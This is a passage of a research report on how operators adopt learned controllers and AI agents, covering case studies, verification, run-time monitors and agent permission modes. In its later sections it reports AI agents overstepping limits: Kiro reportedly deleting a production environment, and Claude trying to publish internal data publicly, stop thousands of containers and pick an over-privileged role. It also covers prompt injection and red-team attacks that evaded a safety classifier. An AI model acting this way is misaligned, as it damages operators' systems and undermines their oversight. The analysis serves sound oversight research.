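Jobs were not randomly assigned to the groups, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the gap. Rzadca and colleagues therefore also followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot. Their reserved but unused memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162, and the number of days on which a job ran out of memory fell from 348 to 48. Autopilot also moved jobs to soft limits, which may have prevented some crashes, and the sample included only jobs that had switched successfully, but these biases alone are unlikely to explain memory savings this large.

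After one team switched to Autopilot, its job began to crash, and the team blamed it for weeks before finding a memory error in their own program. Meta's network engineers had the same experience with DCTCP, which has no learned part.

Much of Autopilot's benefit came from automation rather than learning. Its simple method left 31% of memory unused, compared with at least 46% for limits set by hand, and had less than a sixth as many days with serious crashes. The learned method improved both figures further, but by much less. When Kubernetes added a similar feature for other companies to use, its developers based it on the simple method.

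## Which kinds of evidence persuaded operators?

Operators seem to have relied mostly on measurements from their own systems. In every case of lasting use in the table below, someone had measured the controller on the operator's own equipment, traffic, workloads or chip designs. No operator in the table has publicly named a formal proof as its reason for adopting a controller. But most have published no reasons, so any account of their motives is partly guesswork.

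### Thirteen cases compared

| Case | Who decided | Evidence available | Reason the operators gave | Outcome | Does the account come from the builder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data-center cooling | Google | Live test of the advice, then before-and-after figures | Carrying out the advice by hand took too much effort | Automatic control by 2018 | Yes |
| Trane's two buildings | Trane and facility managers | Alternating days for about three months per site | None published | No lasting use reported | Yes |
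| Meta's data-center cooling | Meta | Simulator, then a pilot in one region | None beyond the pilot's savings | Extended to air-cooled sites | Yes |
| Compira's congestion control | Paying customers | A/B tests on their own traffic | None published | Six years of use, then the company closed | Yes |
| Meta's mvfst-rl | Meta | Emulated networks | None published | Apparently shelved | Yes |
| NVIDIA's congestion control | NVIDIA | Benchmark traffic on real network cards | None published | No production use reported | Yes |
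| Facebook's video rule | Facebook | Simulator, then a week-long A/B test | Engineers could read and adjust it | Unclear after the test | Yes |
| Azure's index tuning | Microsoft and its customers | Query measurements before and after each change | None published for the default setting | Wide use, but off by default | Yes, plus independent consultants |
| OtterTune | Paying customers | Field test at a bank, tuning of live databases | Most of the benefit came in the free month | Closed in 2024 | Yes |
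| AlphaChip | Google's chip team | Blind comparison, full measurements of each layout | None in the team's own words | Layouts in several chips | Yes, plus outside tests of the method |
| Google's virtual-machine model | Google | Tests on past data, pilots, A/B tests | None published | In production | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve's job-placement rule | Google | Simulator, then a test on newer workloads | Better results than RL, and easier to read and debug | In use across the fleet | Yes |
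| Autopilot | Google and its job owners | Staged live tests, dashboards of proposed limits | None published, but few people objected | Nearly half of the fleet's resource use by 2020 | Yes |

AlphaChip is an optimizer and the job-placement rule is a fixed formula, so neither is strictly a learned controller, but Google still had to decide whether to trust them. Eight of the thirteen systems reached lasting production use, if we include Compira's, although the company has closed.

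The builders wrote the main account in all thirteen cases. Where the table gives an operator's reason, it usually comes from the builder too.

### Which explanation fits the cases?

The size of the gain only partly explains which controllers operators adopted. It best explains the adoption of Autopilot, which greatly reduced both wasted memory and crashes, and is least able to explain the fate of OtterTune, which improved a bank's database by up to 50% and still could not keep enough customers. Google also rolled out a rule that recovers only 0.7% of its computing capacity. A saving of that size equals 700 machines at a company with 100,000, but less than one at a company with 100. Rawat, who also examined RL in fields such as video recommendation and ride dispatch, finds that confirmed deployments typically improved on the existing method by only one or two percent.

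Easy reversal explains the adoption of Azure's index tuning well. Customers could tolerate an occasional harmful index because the service removed it automatically. AlphaChip fits this explanation worst, since nobody can move a block of memory after the chip is made, but Google's engineers could measure a layout and reject it before then. In both cases, a mistake could be caught before it did serious harm, which probably matters more than whether the action is reversible in principle. Reversibility is also not enough by itself. Meta could easily have switched new connections back from mvfst-rl to an older controller, but it apparently never put mvfst-rl into production.

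Google's cooling system, which had eight safeguards and let staff take over at any time, is the strongest evidence that operating limits with a fallback persuade operators. The Trane trials support this least, because although that controller had many constraints and a fallback and saved energy at both sites, nobody has reported that either building kept it. Safeguards may matter most earlier, when operators decide whether to allow a live trial. For example, the operator of the Chinese data center that tested offline RL at first let the software control only some of the cooling units.

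Facebook's video rule is the best evidence that readability mattered, because the company gave up some simulated performance to get it. Rawat describes a similar case outside computing, in which a budget hotel chain simplified its pricing controller's output to a single discount so that managers would accept it. Google's cooling system fits this explanation worst, since the staff who handed control to it could not read its neural networks. Most of OtterTune's customers seem to have accepted the right to set limits and approve changes as a substitute for understanding the model.

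It may also help if one organization both bears the risk and keeps the benefit. AlphaChip fits this well, because Google designed the software, paid for the computing time, and owned the chips. Six of the eight systems in lasting use were built and operated by the same company. The worst fit is mvfst-rl, which also had its builder and operator in one company. Meta owned the servers and the transport software, and would have kept the benefit of any improvement. Compira's customers, by contrast, adopted a controller from an outside supplier. Common ownership probably makes a trial easier to start, but it does not determine the outcome.

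The explanation that fits the most cases is that live tests on their own systems persuaded operators. Compira is the best example. Its customers had little reason to trust a small start-up's claims, but they could run its controller beside their own and compare the results. Among the adopted systems, AlphaEvolve's rule fits this explanation least well, because Google chose it using a simulator and recent workloads and published no randomized live test. mvfst-rl and NVIDIA's controller, which have no published tests on customers' traffic, also have no reported production use.

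This pattern does not prove that live tests persuaded anyone. Operators usually have to be partly convinced before they allow a live test, so the test may result from their confidence as much as add to it. Facebook's rule and the Trane controller also did well in live tests without any report of lasting use.

The most plausible account combines several of these explanations. Operators were willing to try a controller when its actions were limited and they could roll it back. Measurements on their own systems then gave them a reason to use it more widely. Whether they kept it depended partly on whether the gain justified the continuing cost.

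### Why past data was not enough

Operators have years of records, so they might hope to use them to judge a new controller without running it. Rawat tested this idea in a simulated market where a firm chose discounts and the true value of six pricing policies was known. The best policy was to offer no discounts, because customers who get used to discounts buy less when the discounts end.

A standard method then estimated each policy's value from past data. Estimates based on randomly chosen discounts were useless for ranking the policies, with a rank correlation of −0.04 with the true values. The correlation rose to 0.70 when the data came from seven different past policies. The random discounts included every possible price, but they kept the market in a state where customers expected moderate discounts. The best policy spent 75% of its time in conditions that made up less than 1% of the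 random data.

The same could happen with a cooling plant or a network. A year of logs may include every individual action but little evidence of what happens after a new policy has chosen differently for a week. Running that policy for a while produces the missing data, which is a good reason to prefer a live trial even when the logs are extensive.

Offline figures can also be higher than live ones. Rawat cites MuZero-RC, a Google DeepMind system that decides how much data to use for each frame when compressing a video. It saved 6.28% of the data at the same quality in offline tests and an average of 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic. The videos differed, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to offline testing, but an operator who planned for 6% would have overestimated the live savings.

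### Formal proofs about neural controllers

Academic researchers have put much effort into a different kind of evidence, mathematical proof that a neural network will or won't do something. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) describes a tool called whiRL 2.0. The user specifies a range of conditions and a behavior that should never occur in them. A solver then searches for an input that produces the behavior, and returns either an example or a proof that no such input exists.

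Some properties concern a sequence of decisions. For example, an engineer may want to know that a congestion controller will eventually slow down if the network stays congested. The tool searches for k consecutive decisions in which the controller fails to slow down despite the congestion. If no such sequence is possible for k = 5, the controller must slow down at least once in any five consecutive decisions while the congestion lasts.

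Amir and colleagues proved this for Aurora, an RL congestion controller. The proof took about four and a half hours, although Aurora's network has one hidden layer of only 48 neurons. A matching proof, that Aurora eventually speeds up when conditions are excellent, needed a sequence length of only k = 2 and took seconds. Proof time can grow very quickly as the sequence gets longer, and tools of this kind cannot handle networks with millions of parameters.

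The tool also exposed a serious fault in DeepRM, an RL system that assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs. When the queue was full of identical jobs, DeepRM always ranked starting the second job above waiting, even if the machines had no free capacity. An average benchmark score would not reveal this fault.

A proof about a learned controller does not carry over to a retrained copy. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they had similar average rewards, and found that the copies could behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. The Trane controller retrained every day, so it would have needed a new proof each time.

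A proof can be correct but verify the wrong property. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which presents a competing tool, reports that whiRL's creators confirmed a mistake in their published results for Aurora. They had mistranslated a property into the solver's language. An operator who relies on a proof therefore has to check the property being proved as carefully as the controller.

### Training a controller to be provable

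Researchers can include the proof in a network's training instead of testing the network once it is finished. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) did this for Orca, the RL controller that adjusts Cubic's decisions, using a method later renamed Canopy. Orca multiplies Cubic's congestion window, the amount of data allowed in transit, by 2<sup>2a</sup>, where a is the network's output and lies between −1 and 1, so it can cut the window to a quarter of its size or make it four times as large.

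One property they wanted was that the window should not grow when delays are long. At each training step, a verifier takes the whole range of long delays and calculates the range of changes that the controller might make. Suppose that this range runs from −6 to +2 packets. Three quarters of it is acceptable, so the controller gets a score of 0.75 instead of simply failing. Training then aims to increase

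(1 − λ) R + λ V

where R is Orca's ordinary reward, V is the verifier's score, and λ sets how much the proof counts. The main tests used λ = 0.25.

The resulting controller fully satisfied the property in 50 to 71% of time steps, depending on the type of network and on whether delays were long or short (when delays are short, the window should not shrink). This was 1.8 to 6.5 times as often as Orca. Yang and colleagues trained another version so that an error of up to 5% in measuring delay would change its window by no more than 1%. They could certify this in 44 to 70% of steps, compared with fewer than 5% for Orca. The training also helped ordinary performance. On links with large buffers, the controller trained on the first property had 95th-percentile delays 29 to 78% shorter than Orca's.

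These are real improvements, but a property is not guaranteed in the everyday sense when a third or half of the steps lack a certificate. The verifier also varies only the delay and fixes the other inputs at the values observed at that moment, so the certificate covers fewer situations than an operator might assume. All the tests ran on emulated links.

No public account of the thirteen cases cites such a proof as a reason for deploying a controller. This may be because operators don't find proofs persuasive, but it seems at least as likely that production systems seldom contain the kind of neural network these tools check. Michael Schapira, who helped create Aurora and whiRL, also co-founded Compira, but the controller Compira sold used a short formula with no neural network. Facebook also tested a formula, and NVIDIA used small decision trees.

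Tschand and colleagues claim that adoption follows verification infrastructure. The claim is reasonable if verification includes A/B tests, chip-design tools and checks after each database change, but it has little support in these cases if verification means formal proofs about a neural network. They also point out that the secrecy around AlphaChip made it hard for other researchers to trust the results, though Google's own chip team still used it.

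### Monitors that act while the controller runs

Run-time monitors switch to a fallback when a controller misbehaves, and they require no proof in advance. Production systems already contain simple versions, such as the automatic failover in Google's cooling system and the brakes in Compira's sender. The builders of these systems describe the safeguards as essential. No customer or plant operator has said publicly that a monitor was the deciding factor in adoption, but run-time monitoring is still the area of academic safety work that most closely matches what companies have deployed.

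Newer research tries to make the switch less abrupt. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use a trusted old policy to limit how far a new one may depart from it. They compare how likely each policy is to take a given action, and cap the ratio

π<sub>new</sub>(a | s) / π<sub>old</sub>(a | s) ≤ β

β limits how often the new policy may take an action relative to the old one. If the old policy takes an action 2% of the time and β is 3, the new one may take it up to roughly 6% of the time. The method uses data from the old policy to choose the largest β that keeps the average violation rate below a level the user sets. The system behaves like the old policy when β is close to zero and like the new one when β is high.

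This method would appeal to operators because they would only have to say how many violations are acceptable. But a typical hand-written rule always takes the same action in the same conditions. Every other action has a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by three, so the new policy could never do anything different. Operators would first have to add random variation to the old rule, as Google's researchers did when they made small random changes to the fans on a server floor. The method also assumes that the environment does not change. Prinster and colleagues tested it on tasks including medical questions and molecule design, but not on infrastructure.

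*Can We Trust AI in 6G?* (2026) proposes monitoring why a controller makes each decision, whereas most monitors check only its outputs. Its example is a controller that decides when a mobile network should pass a phone from one cell to another. Under the standard, this handover should happen when a neighboring cell's signal is sufficiently stronger. For each decision, the monitor checks whether the parts of the controller that represent this condition are active and whether the decision follows from them. It can then flag a correct handover made for some other reason, which a test of outputs alone would pass even though the same reasoning might fail later.

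### Tools that explain a neural network

Several researchers believe that operators reject learned systems mainly because they cannot understand them. *A NetAI Manifesto (Part I)*, by Willinger, Gupta and colleagues, says that network operators remain "very reluctant" to use such systems in production for this reason. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, by Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019), describes a "general fear" of them. Both groups include people who build explanation tools, so they stand to benefit if this diagnosis is accepted. It is still plausible, because data-center operators and OtterTune's customers raised similar concerns.

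Meng and colleagues created Metis, which turns a neural controller into a decision tree. Metis records the network's actions in many situations and fits a tree to them. It then runs the tree, and wherever the tree goes off course, it adds the action the network would have taken to the training data. Situations where a bad action would do more harm get more weight. Finally, Metis prunes the tree until it is small enough for a person to read.

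The trees performed within 2% of the original networks. One of those networks was Pensieve, the RL controller for choosing video quality, which avoided two of its six video versions almost entirely. On a steady connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice was always the 2,850-kilobit version, but Pensieve chose it only 0.4% of the time. Otherwise it alternated between a lower-quality version and one that was too large for the connection. Other researchers had already noticed this problem, but the tree made it easier to fix. Meng and colleagues added more examples of the two rarely used versions to the tree's training data, and the new tree scored about 1% better than the original network.

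A decision tree is also much smaller than a neural network. In the tests, Pensieve's network added more than nine seconds to a web page's load time on a typical connection, while the tree added 0.06 seconds. A company might therefore choose the tree for its speed and never read its rules. NVIDIA converted its network into trees mainly for speed.

Trustee, a similar tool presented in *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022), produces a decision tree and a report on possible weaknesses, such as reliance on a coincidence in the training data. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes using Trustee on models that classify network traffic. The trees suggested that the models relied on each packet's time-to-live value, a counter that limits how many routers the packet can pass through. That value can depend on how researchers generated the test traffic, so a model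 may score well without learning anything useful. After the team collected better data, the obvious shortcut disappeared from the tree.

These were classifiers, not controllers, but an operator would want to catch the same kind of fault in either. The weakness of both tools is that the tree is only a copy of the network, so it may match the network in ordinary conditions but differ in the rare ones that cause outages. Facebook's formula, for example, fell furthest behind the neural network in the worst simulated cases. An operator can avoid this problem by deploying the readable copy instead of the network, since the explanation is then exact.

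Among publicly documented cases, Facebook's decision to test a formula instead of a neural network comes closest to a deployment choice based on explanation. Facebook's engineers used a simpler method than Metis, although Hongzi Mao, who led the work, also helped create Metis. There is no public account of Metis or Trustee leading to a decision to put a controller into production.

### Would a regulated industry require proofs?

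The companies in the table could mostly choose their own standard of evidence. A company that makes aircraft or medical devices may need approval from a regulator, who does not benefit from the savings and may reasonably demand a proof. Cloud companies' lack of interest in proofs is therefore weak evidence of what such a regulator would want.

Live trials may also be unacceptable in those industries. Rawat's survey found no confirmed RL deployment in healthcare, and Rawat suggests that this is partly because hospitals cannot cheaply or safely experiment on live decisions. If live measurement persuades most operators, an industry that cannot do it needs other evidence, and proofs are an obvious candidate.

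Current tools would meet only part of that demand. A regulator would have to accept a proof about a small network, agree that it covers the right property, and require a new one after every retraining. It may be easier to prove things about what an AI produces than about the AI itself. Tschand and colleagues find that the most reliable chip design workflows already use independent tools to check each result. Such checks work for a circuit or a piece of code, which stays the same afterward, but are much harder for a neural controller that keeps making new decisions.

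### Failures that nobody announced

Companies have little reason to publish their failures, so the published record can greatly overstate how often operators adopt learned controllers. Suppose companies build 100 controllers, adopt 20 and shelve 80. If they publish half of the successes and 5% of the failures, readers will see ten successes and four failures, and will conclude that the adoption rate is 71% when it is actually 20%.

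Unreported failures also make it harder to compare explanations. Live tests look important because nearly all the adopted systems had them. If companies also ran live tests on most of the controllers they quietly shelved, the tests might still be necessary, but they would not explain why one controller was adopted and another was shelved.

The published cases also come from a narrow group. Rawat notes that almost all confirmed RL deployments belong to a few very large technology companies, which have the traffic, engineers and records to support them. Many papers that describe their results as "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data. To count a deployment, Rawat requires an account of what the learner controlled, how it reached production, what safeguards it had and how its effect was measured. Several systems in the table might not meet the requirement on measurement.

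The reasons companies give may be incomplete. Google was promoting AlphaEvolve when it praised the system's readable code, and OtterTune's co-founder had his own technology to defend. Outsiders usually can't tell whether an operator who calls a controller a black box really objects to its opacity or lacks the staff to maintain it.

Withdrawals are especially hard to find. No operator in the thirteen cases publicly took a whole controller out of service because it had performed badly. The nearest examples are the closures of OtterTune and Compira, which ended the service for every customer, including any who were satisfied. Microsoft retreated from its 2018 plans by leaving index creation off by default on Azure, but customers can still turn it on. All the other documented reversals concern individual changes, such as a single index.

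Withdrawals may be more common than the public record shows, because a company can switch off a controller without telling anyone, and the paper that announced it stays online. If Facebook had removed its video rule a month after the test, for example, the record would look the same.

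## How are organizations admitting AI agents to production operations?

Organizations have mostly admitted AI agents to production to investigate problems. The agents can read logs and settings freely but usually need a person's approval to change anything. Some suppliers began to relax this requirement in 2026. AWS let its operations agent carry out repairs, and Anthropic replaced approval prompts with an automated check as the default in its coding agent.

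### From alert to repair

Operations agents respond to alerts that would otherwise wake an engineer. AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* describes an agent that starts investigating automatically as soon as a monitoring tool or ticketing system reports an incident. The agent examines measurements, logs, code changes and recent deployments, then names a root cause and proposes a fix. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that such agents are helping smaller teams find causes and install patches faster.

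Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* describes an example of the company's own product, Azure SRE Agent, in use (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running). At 3:47 a.m. an alert reports high memory use on a web service. The agent finds that memory is at 94% and has been climbing since 1:30, that nobody has deployed new code, and that a restart solved a similar problem before. It proposes a restart, an engineer presses a button to approve it, and memory use falls to 42%.

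The agent's final check is useful but can miss the underlying fault. If the program leaks memory, a restart only postpones the problem, but the agent would still record a success, and that record would support another restart next time. Microsoft contrasts the agent with a script, which always does the same thing. The agent may restart a service in one case and give it more capacity in another. That makes it more useful than a script, but an engineer can't inspect its decision rule beforehand.

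Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro also reach production. An agent that can run commands on an engineer's computer can often use the same access to release software or change cloud settings.

### What the agents may do without asking

Permissions determine which resources Azure's agent can reach, and a separate run mode determines whether it needs approval before acting. A new agent can only read. The customer can then let it change one resource, a group of resources, or everything in a subscription. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes the two main modes. In Review mode, the agent proposes each change to Azure infrastructure and waits for an administrator's approval. In Autonomous mode, it acts and reports afterward.

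A new agent starts in Review mode, but each incident response plan has its own setting, which defaults to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, so a customer who accepts the defaults does not follow this recommendation. Permissions still limit the risk. According to Microsoft, if an autonomous plan calls for a restart and the agent has only read access, the agent must ask an administrator to authorize the restart with the administrator's own credentials.

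Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails, post to a team's chat and query outside data sources without approval. Administrators can restrict these actions with a rule for each tool, but Microsoft's *Tool access policies* warns that an administrator's custom check, called a hook, can override even a general ban. An operator may therefore have to look at the agent's permissions, two levels of run mode, the tool rules and any hooks to find out whether it may take a particular action.

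Until August 25, 2026, AWS DevOps Agent could not change a customer's resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases. AWS's security documentation presented this restriction as a protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a log. Now that the agent can make changes, AWS has to rely more on other protections.

Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the new feature that week. The customer first gives the agent a role, which sets the most it could ever do. For each change, AWS then issues temporary credentials that cover only

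role ∩ approved operation ∩ supported list

where ∩ means that an action must be in every one of these sets. The supported list is AWS's own. This matters because the standard role is broad. It allows almost everything except managing identities and credentials, though AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) describes its purpose as making changes that an operator has approved.

Takayama deliberately broke a demonstration system in two ways. Takayama first deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent produced a repair plan but could not carry it out because adding a firewall rule was not on the list of supported actions, even though the role allowed it. In the second test, the agent found a fault in a network route, asked for approval and added the route, and the application recovered. These tests show how the controls work, but not how often the agent's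 diagnoses are right.

| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| Changing a resource | Approval in Review mode, none in Autonomous mode | Approval every time |
| Deleting a resource | Never | Never, even with approval |
| Changing access rights | Possible if the agent's own identity has that right | Never if the change would loosen the agent's own boundaries |
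| Record kept | The action, its trigger and its result | Every reasoning step, which the agent cannot edit afterward |

Both companies single out deletion because it is often hard to undo, but a ban on deletion does not cover every irreversible action. An update can overwrite a setting that nobody wrote down, and a restart can lose work held in memory. The ban also makes some mistakes harder to reverse, because a person has to delete any unnecessary resource that Azure's agent creates. The repair cycle that Microsoft describes ends with checking whether the fix worked and does not include automatic reversal, which Azure's index-tuning service relies on.

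AWS also does not let the agent change the boundaries on its own permissions. This restriction is close to Tan's distinction between making decisions and changing the decider.

### How long do agents work before a person steps in?

In the best available survey, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), 68% of respondents said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said it takes fewer than five. These figures come from the 60 people who answered the question, out of 86 whose systems were in production or on trial with real users. Between April and November 2025, the study surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams.

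The interviewed teams gave several reasons for these limits, including that the problems are hard and the agents' plans are unpredictable. A simple calculation illustrates the second reason. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and the agent never corrects itself, it gets every step right 82% of the time in a 10-step plan, but only 13% of the time in a 100-step plan. Agents correct some of their own mistakes, so the real decline is probably less steep.

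Several of the interviewed teams used agents in operations, and they limited them in different ways:

- One team's agent could only read production data and write bug reports for engineers.
- Another team's agent recommended actions, and engineers carried them out.
- A third team let its agent explore freely, but only in an isolated copy of the environment, with strict tests before any change reached production.
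- A fourth team gave its agent the same access as the person using it.

These teams had less systematic evidence than the operators of learned controllers. Fifteen of the 20 had no standard set of test tasks and relied on A/B tests, users' comments and monitoring. In the survey, only 39% had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the same work. Such comparisons are hard because an agent often replaces a mixture of procedures, old software and human judgment. Trane could run its old cooling rules and the new controller on alternate days, but a company can't easily switch part of a department back and forth between its old way of working and an agent.

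An agent's good track record may also not last when its language model changes. One team found that newer models could break its agent's workflow, so it kept older models running alongside them. The operator of a learned cooling controller usually knows when the model changes, but a company that rents a language model depends on its supplier's schedule.

Pan and colleagues recruited survey respondents partly through their own networks and events, so the percentages may not hold for companies in general. They also studied only agents in use, so their results can't show how many projects companies canceled. Some of the 220 respondents they set aside were presumably still building their agents, so 220 is not a count of failed projects. Consultancies' figures on cancellations don't provide that count either, because they are forecasts.

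People also seem to give agents more freedom as they get used to them. An Anthropic study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined people who started using Claude Code after September 19, 2025. The more experienced users more often let it run without approving each action. Anthropic interprets this as trust building gradually, and concludes that users give models less freedom than the models could handle.

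Explanations other than trust are possible. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that some users may have just been configuring it to their preferences. People who distrusted it may also have stopped using it, leaving more trusting users in the experienced group. The study is also mainly evidence about programming. In Anthropic's data, software engineering made up nearly half of the actions agents took through its public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

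### The Kiro outage

Giving an agent the same access as its user is convenient, but it makes the agent's safety depend on that person's permissions. AWS had this kind of problem with Kiro, its own coding agent, in December 2025. Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed for 13 hours in one of AWS's 39 regions.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro had caused the failure, citing unnamed people at the company. One of them said the agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", according to TechTarget. Kiro normally asks for authorization before it acts. But Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as saying the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* adds that AWS treated Kiro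 as an extension of the engineer, so Kiro could make the change without anyone else's approval.

An Amazon spokesperson blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said there had been only one outage, while the newspaper's sources described at least two. Both accounts may be right, because the earlier incident reportedly did not affect any service that customers use.

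Amazon's explanation is correct but incomplete. Tighter permissions would have prevented the outage, but permissions only limit what an agent can do. If the reports are accurate, Kiro chose to delete a working environment, whereas an ordinary script with the same access would have deleted it only if someone had written that command. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the settings. The employees who spoke to the newspaper may also have had motives, since Amazon had been pressing its staff to use Kiro instead of competing products.

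The diagnosis also determined the remedy. Amazon said it had added "numerous safeguards", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. There is no indication in these reports that it withdrew Kiro. AWS's operations agent now will not delete resources even when a person approves the deletion. That rule would block the action attributed to Kiro, but it may be unrelated to the outage.

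### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

Requiring a second person's approval might have prevented the Kiro outage, but only if that person had read the request carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless.

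Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the experiment measured. Partway through, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

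Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated check replaces the approval requests. The check is a classifier that looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's totals imply these results for each combination:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
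| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both a tester's approval and a pass from the check would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, so the testers added almost nothing. However, they had little at stake, because the code was not theirs and they could not damage a real system. An engineer deciding whether to restart an employer's payment service would probably be more careful.

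The experiment also doesn't account for false alarms. A check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate, but some indirect evidence suggests that auto mode is not that strict. At Gusto, a company that uses it, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action. Claude Code also goes back to asking for approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session.

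These results bear on how operators move an agent from advisory to automatic mode. Microsoft advises Azure customers to watch their agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then switch the kinds of action they always approve to Autonomous mode. This is sensible only if the approvals are informative. Suppose that one in 20 proposals is wrong and an engineer reviews 40 of them. If the engineer notices 13.6% of the wrong ones, the chance of approving all 40 is

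(1 − 0.05 × 0.136)<sup>40</sup> ≈ 76%.

An engineer who noticed 90% of the wrong repairs would approve all 40 only about 16% of the time. In practice, the service often fails to recover after a bad repair, which gives the engineer evidence that this calculation leaves out. But a customer following Microsoft's advice would still do better to count successful repairs than approvals.

People seem to pay more attention when the decision is larger. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, a higher rate than for single commands. A plan is easier to disagree with on grounds of taste, so not all of those rejections concern safety. Still, the difference suggests that operators should ask for fewer approvals, and for larger decisions.

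### Replacing the person who approves

Many users had already stopped reviewing individual commands before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so even occasional interruptions add up. For these users, an automated check was often the only practical alternative to having no check.

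On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In late October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. It has been slower with large organizations and will email their administrators before changing the default.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions from people who had agreed to share their data. If sessions in the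 two modes are flagged for different reasons, the percentages could differ even if the modes are equally safe.

Outside tests found faults that Anthropic could fix. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to defeat the classifier, so the 7% miss rate does not predict how often it would miss an ordinary mistake.

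The check also stopped some serious actions inside Anthropic. In one case, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 containers and had prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. In a third, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full control of the account. Each time, Claude was trying to complete a legitimate task, and its permissions alone would apparently not have stopped it. In the first two cases, as in the reports about Kiro, the agent responded to an obstacle or a large job by doing something far more drastic than the task required.

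Anthropic chose these examples from its own records, and it benefits if customers let its agent work for longer. It says its business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but the most enthusiastic users may have adopted it first.

Some companies have given their agents more authority on this basis. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Gusto adopted it because constant approval requests were pushing engineers to turn off the checks entirely. At Adobe and Nuro, agents work unattended, but people review the finished code changes. Moving human approval to this later point is often a good trade for code, which engineers can test and reject before release, but it would do much less for a command that takes effect immediately on a live server.

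Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Despite its results, it recommends that people themselves review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

AWS is now offering a different substitute for human approval. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Greenlight, a service that AWS announced in preview on December 1, 2026. Customers write rules for what an agent may do, and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agent will stay within them. AWS says this avoids making agents wait for people, and that a company will have to verify each rule only once instead of testing an agent in one situation after another.

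This is a change from the record of learned controllers, in which no operator publicly named a formal proof as its reason for adopting a controller. Greenlight is too new to show whether proofs will persuade customers. Its guarantees will depend on the rules customers write. A rule against deleting production environments could have stopped the action attributed to Kiro, but only if someone had thought to write it beforehand. AWS apparently did not know how broad its engineer's permissions were until after the outage.

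## How do AI agents differ from the controllers in this record?

Most of the learned controllers that companies adopted had narrow jobs, choosing from a short list of actions. Engineers could measure the result within minutes or days, easily undo a bad change, and return to an older rule. The controllers also ran on systems stable enough for repeated tests. How well an AI agent meets these conditions depends as much on its task as on the kind of AI. An agent repairing an outage meets few of them, but one that writes a code change can meet most, because engineers can test the change before release and restore the old version afterward.

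### Adding an index compared with ending an outage

| Condition | Azure's service adding an index | An agent repairing an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of actions | Creates or drops an index | Restarts, rollbacks, new settings or new code, on any service it can reach |
| Quick measurement | 30 minutes to 72 hours | Minutes for recovery, longer to know whether the repair lasts |
| Known fallback | The database without the index | Usually an engineer |
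| Cheap reversal | Drops the index | Depends on the action |
| Stable system | Mostly the same queries before and after | Each outage may be new, and several may overlap |

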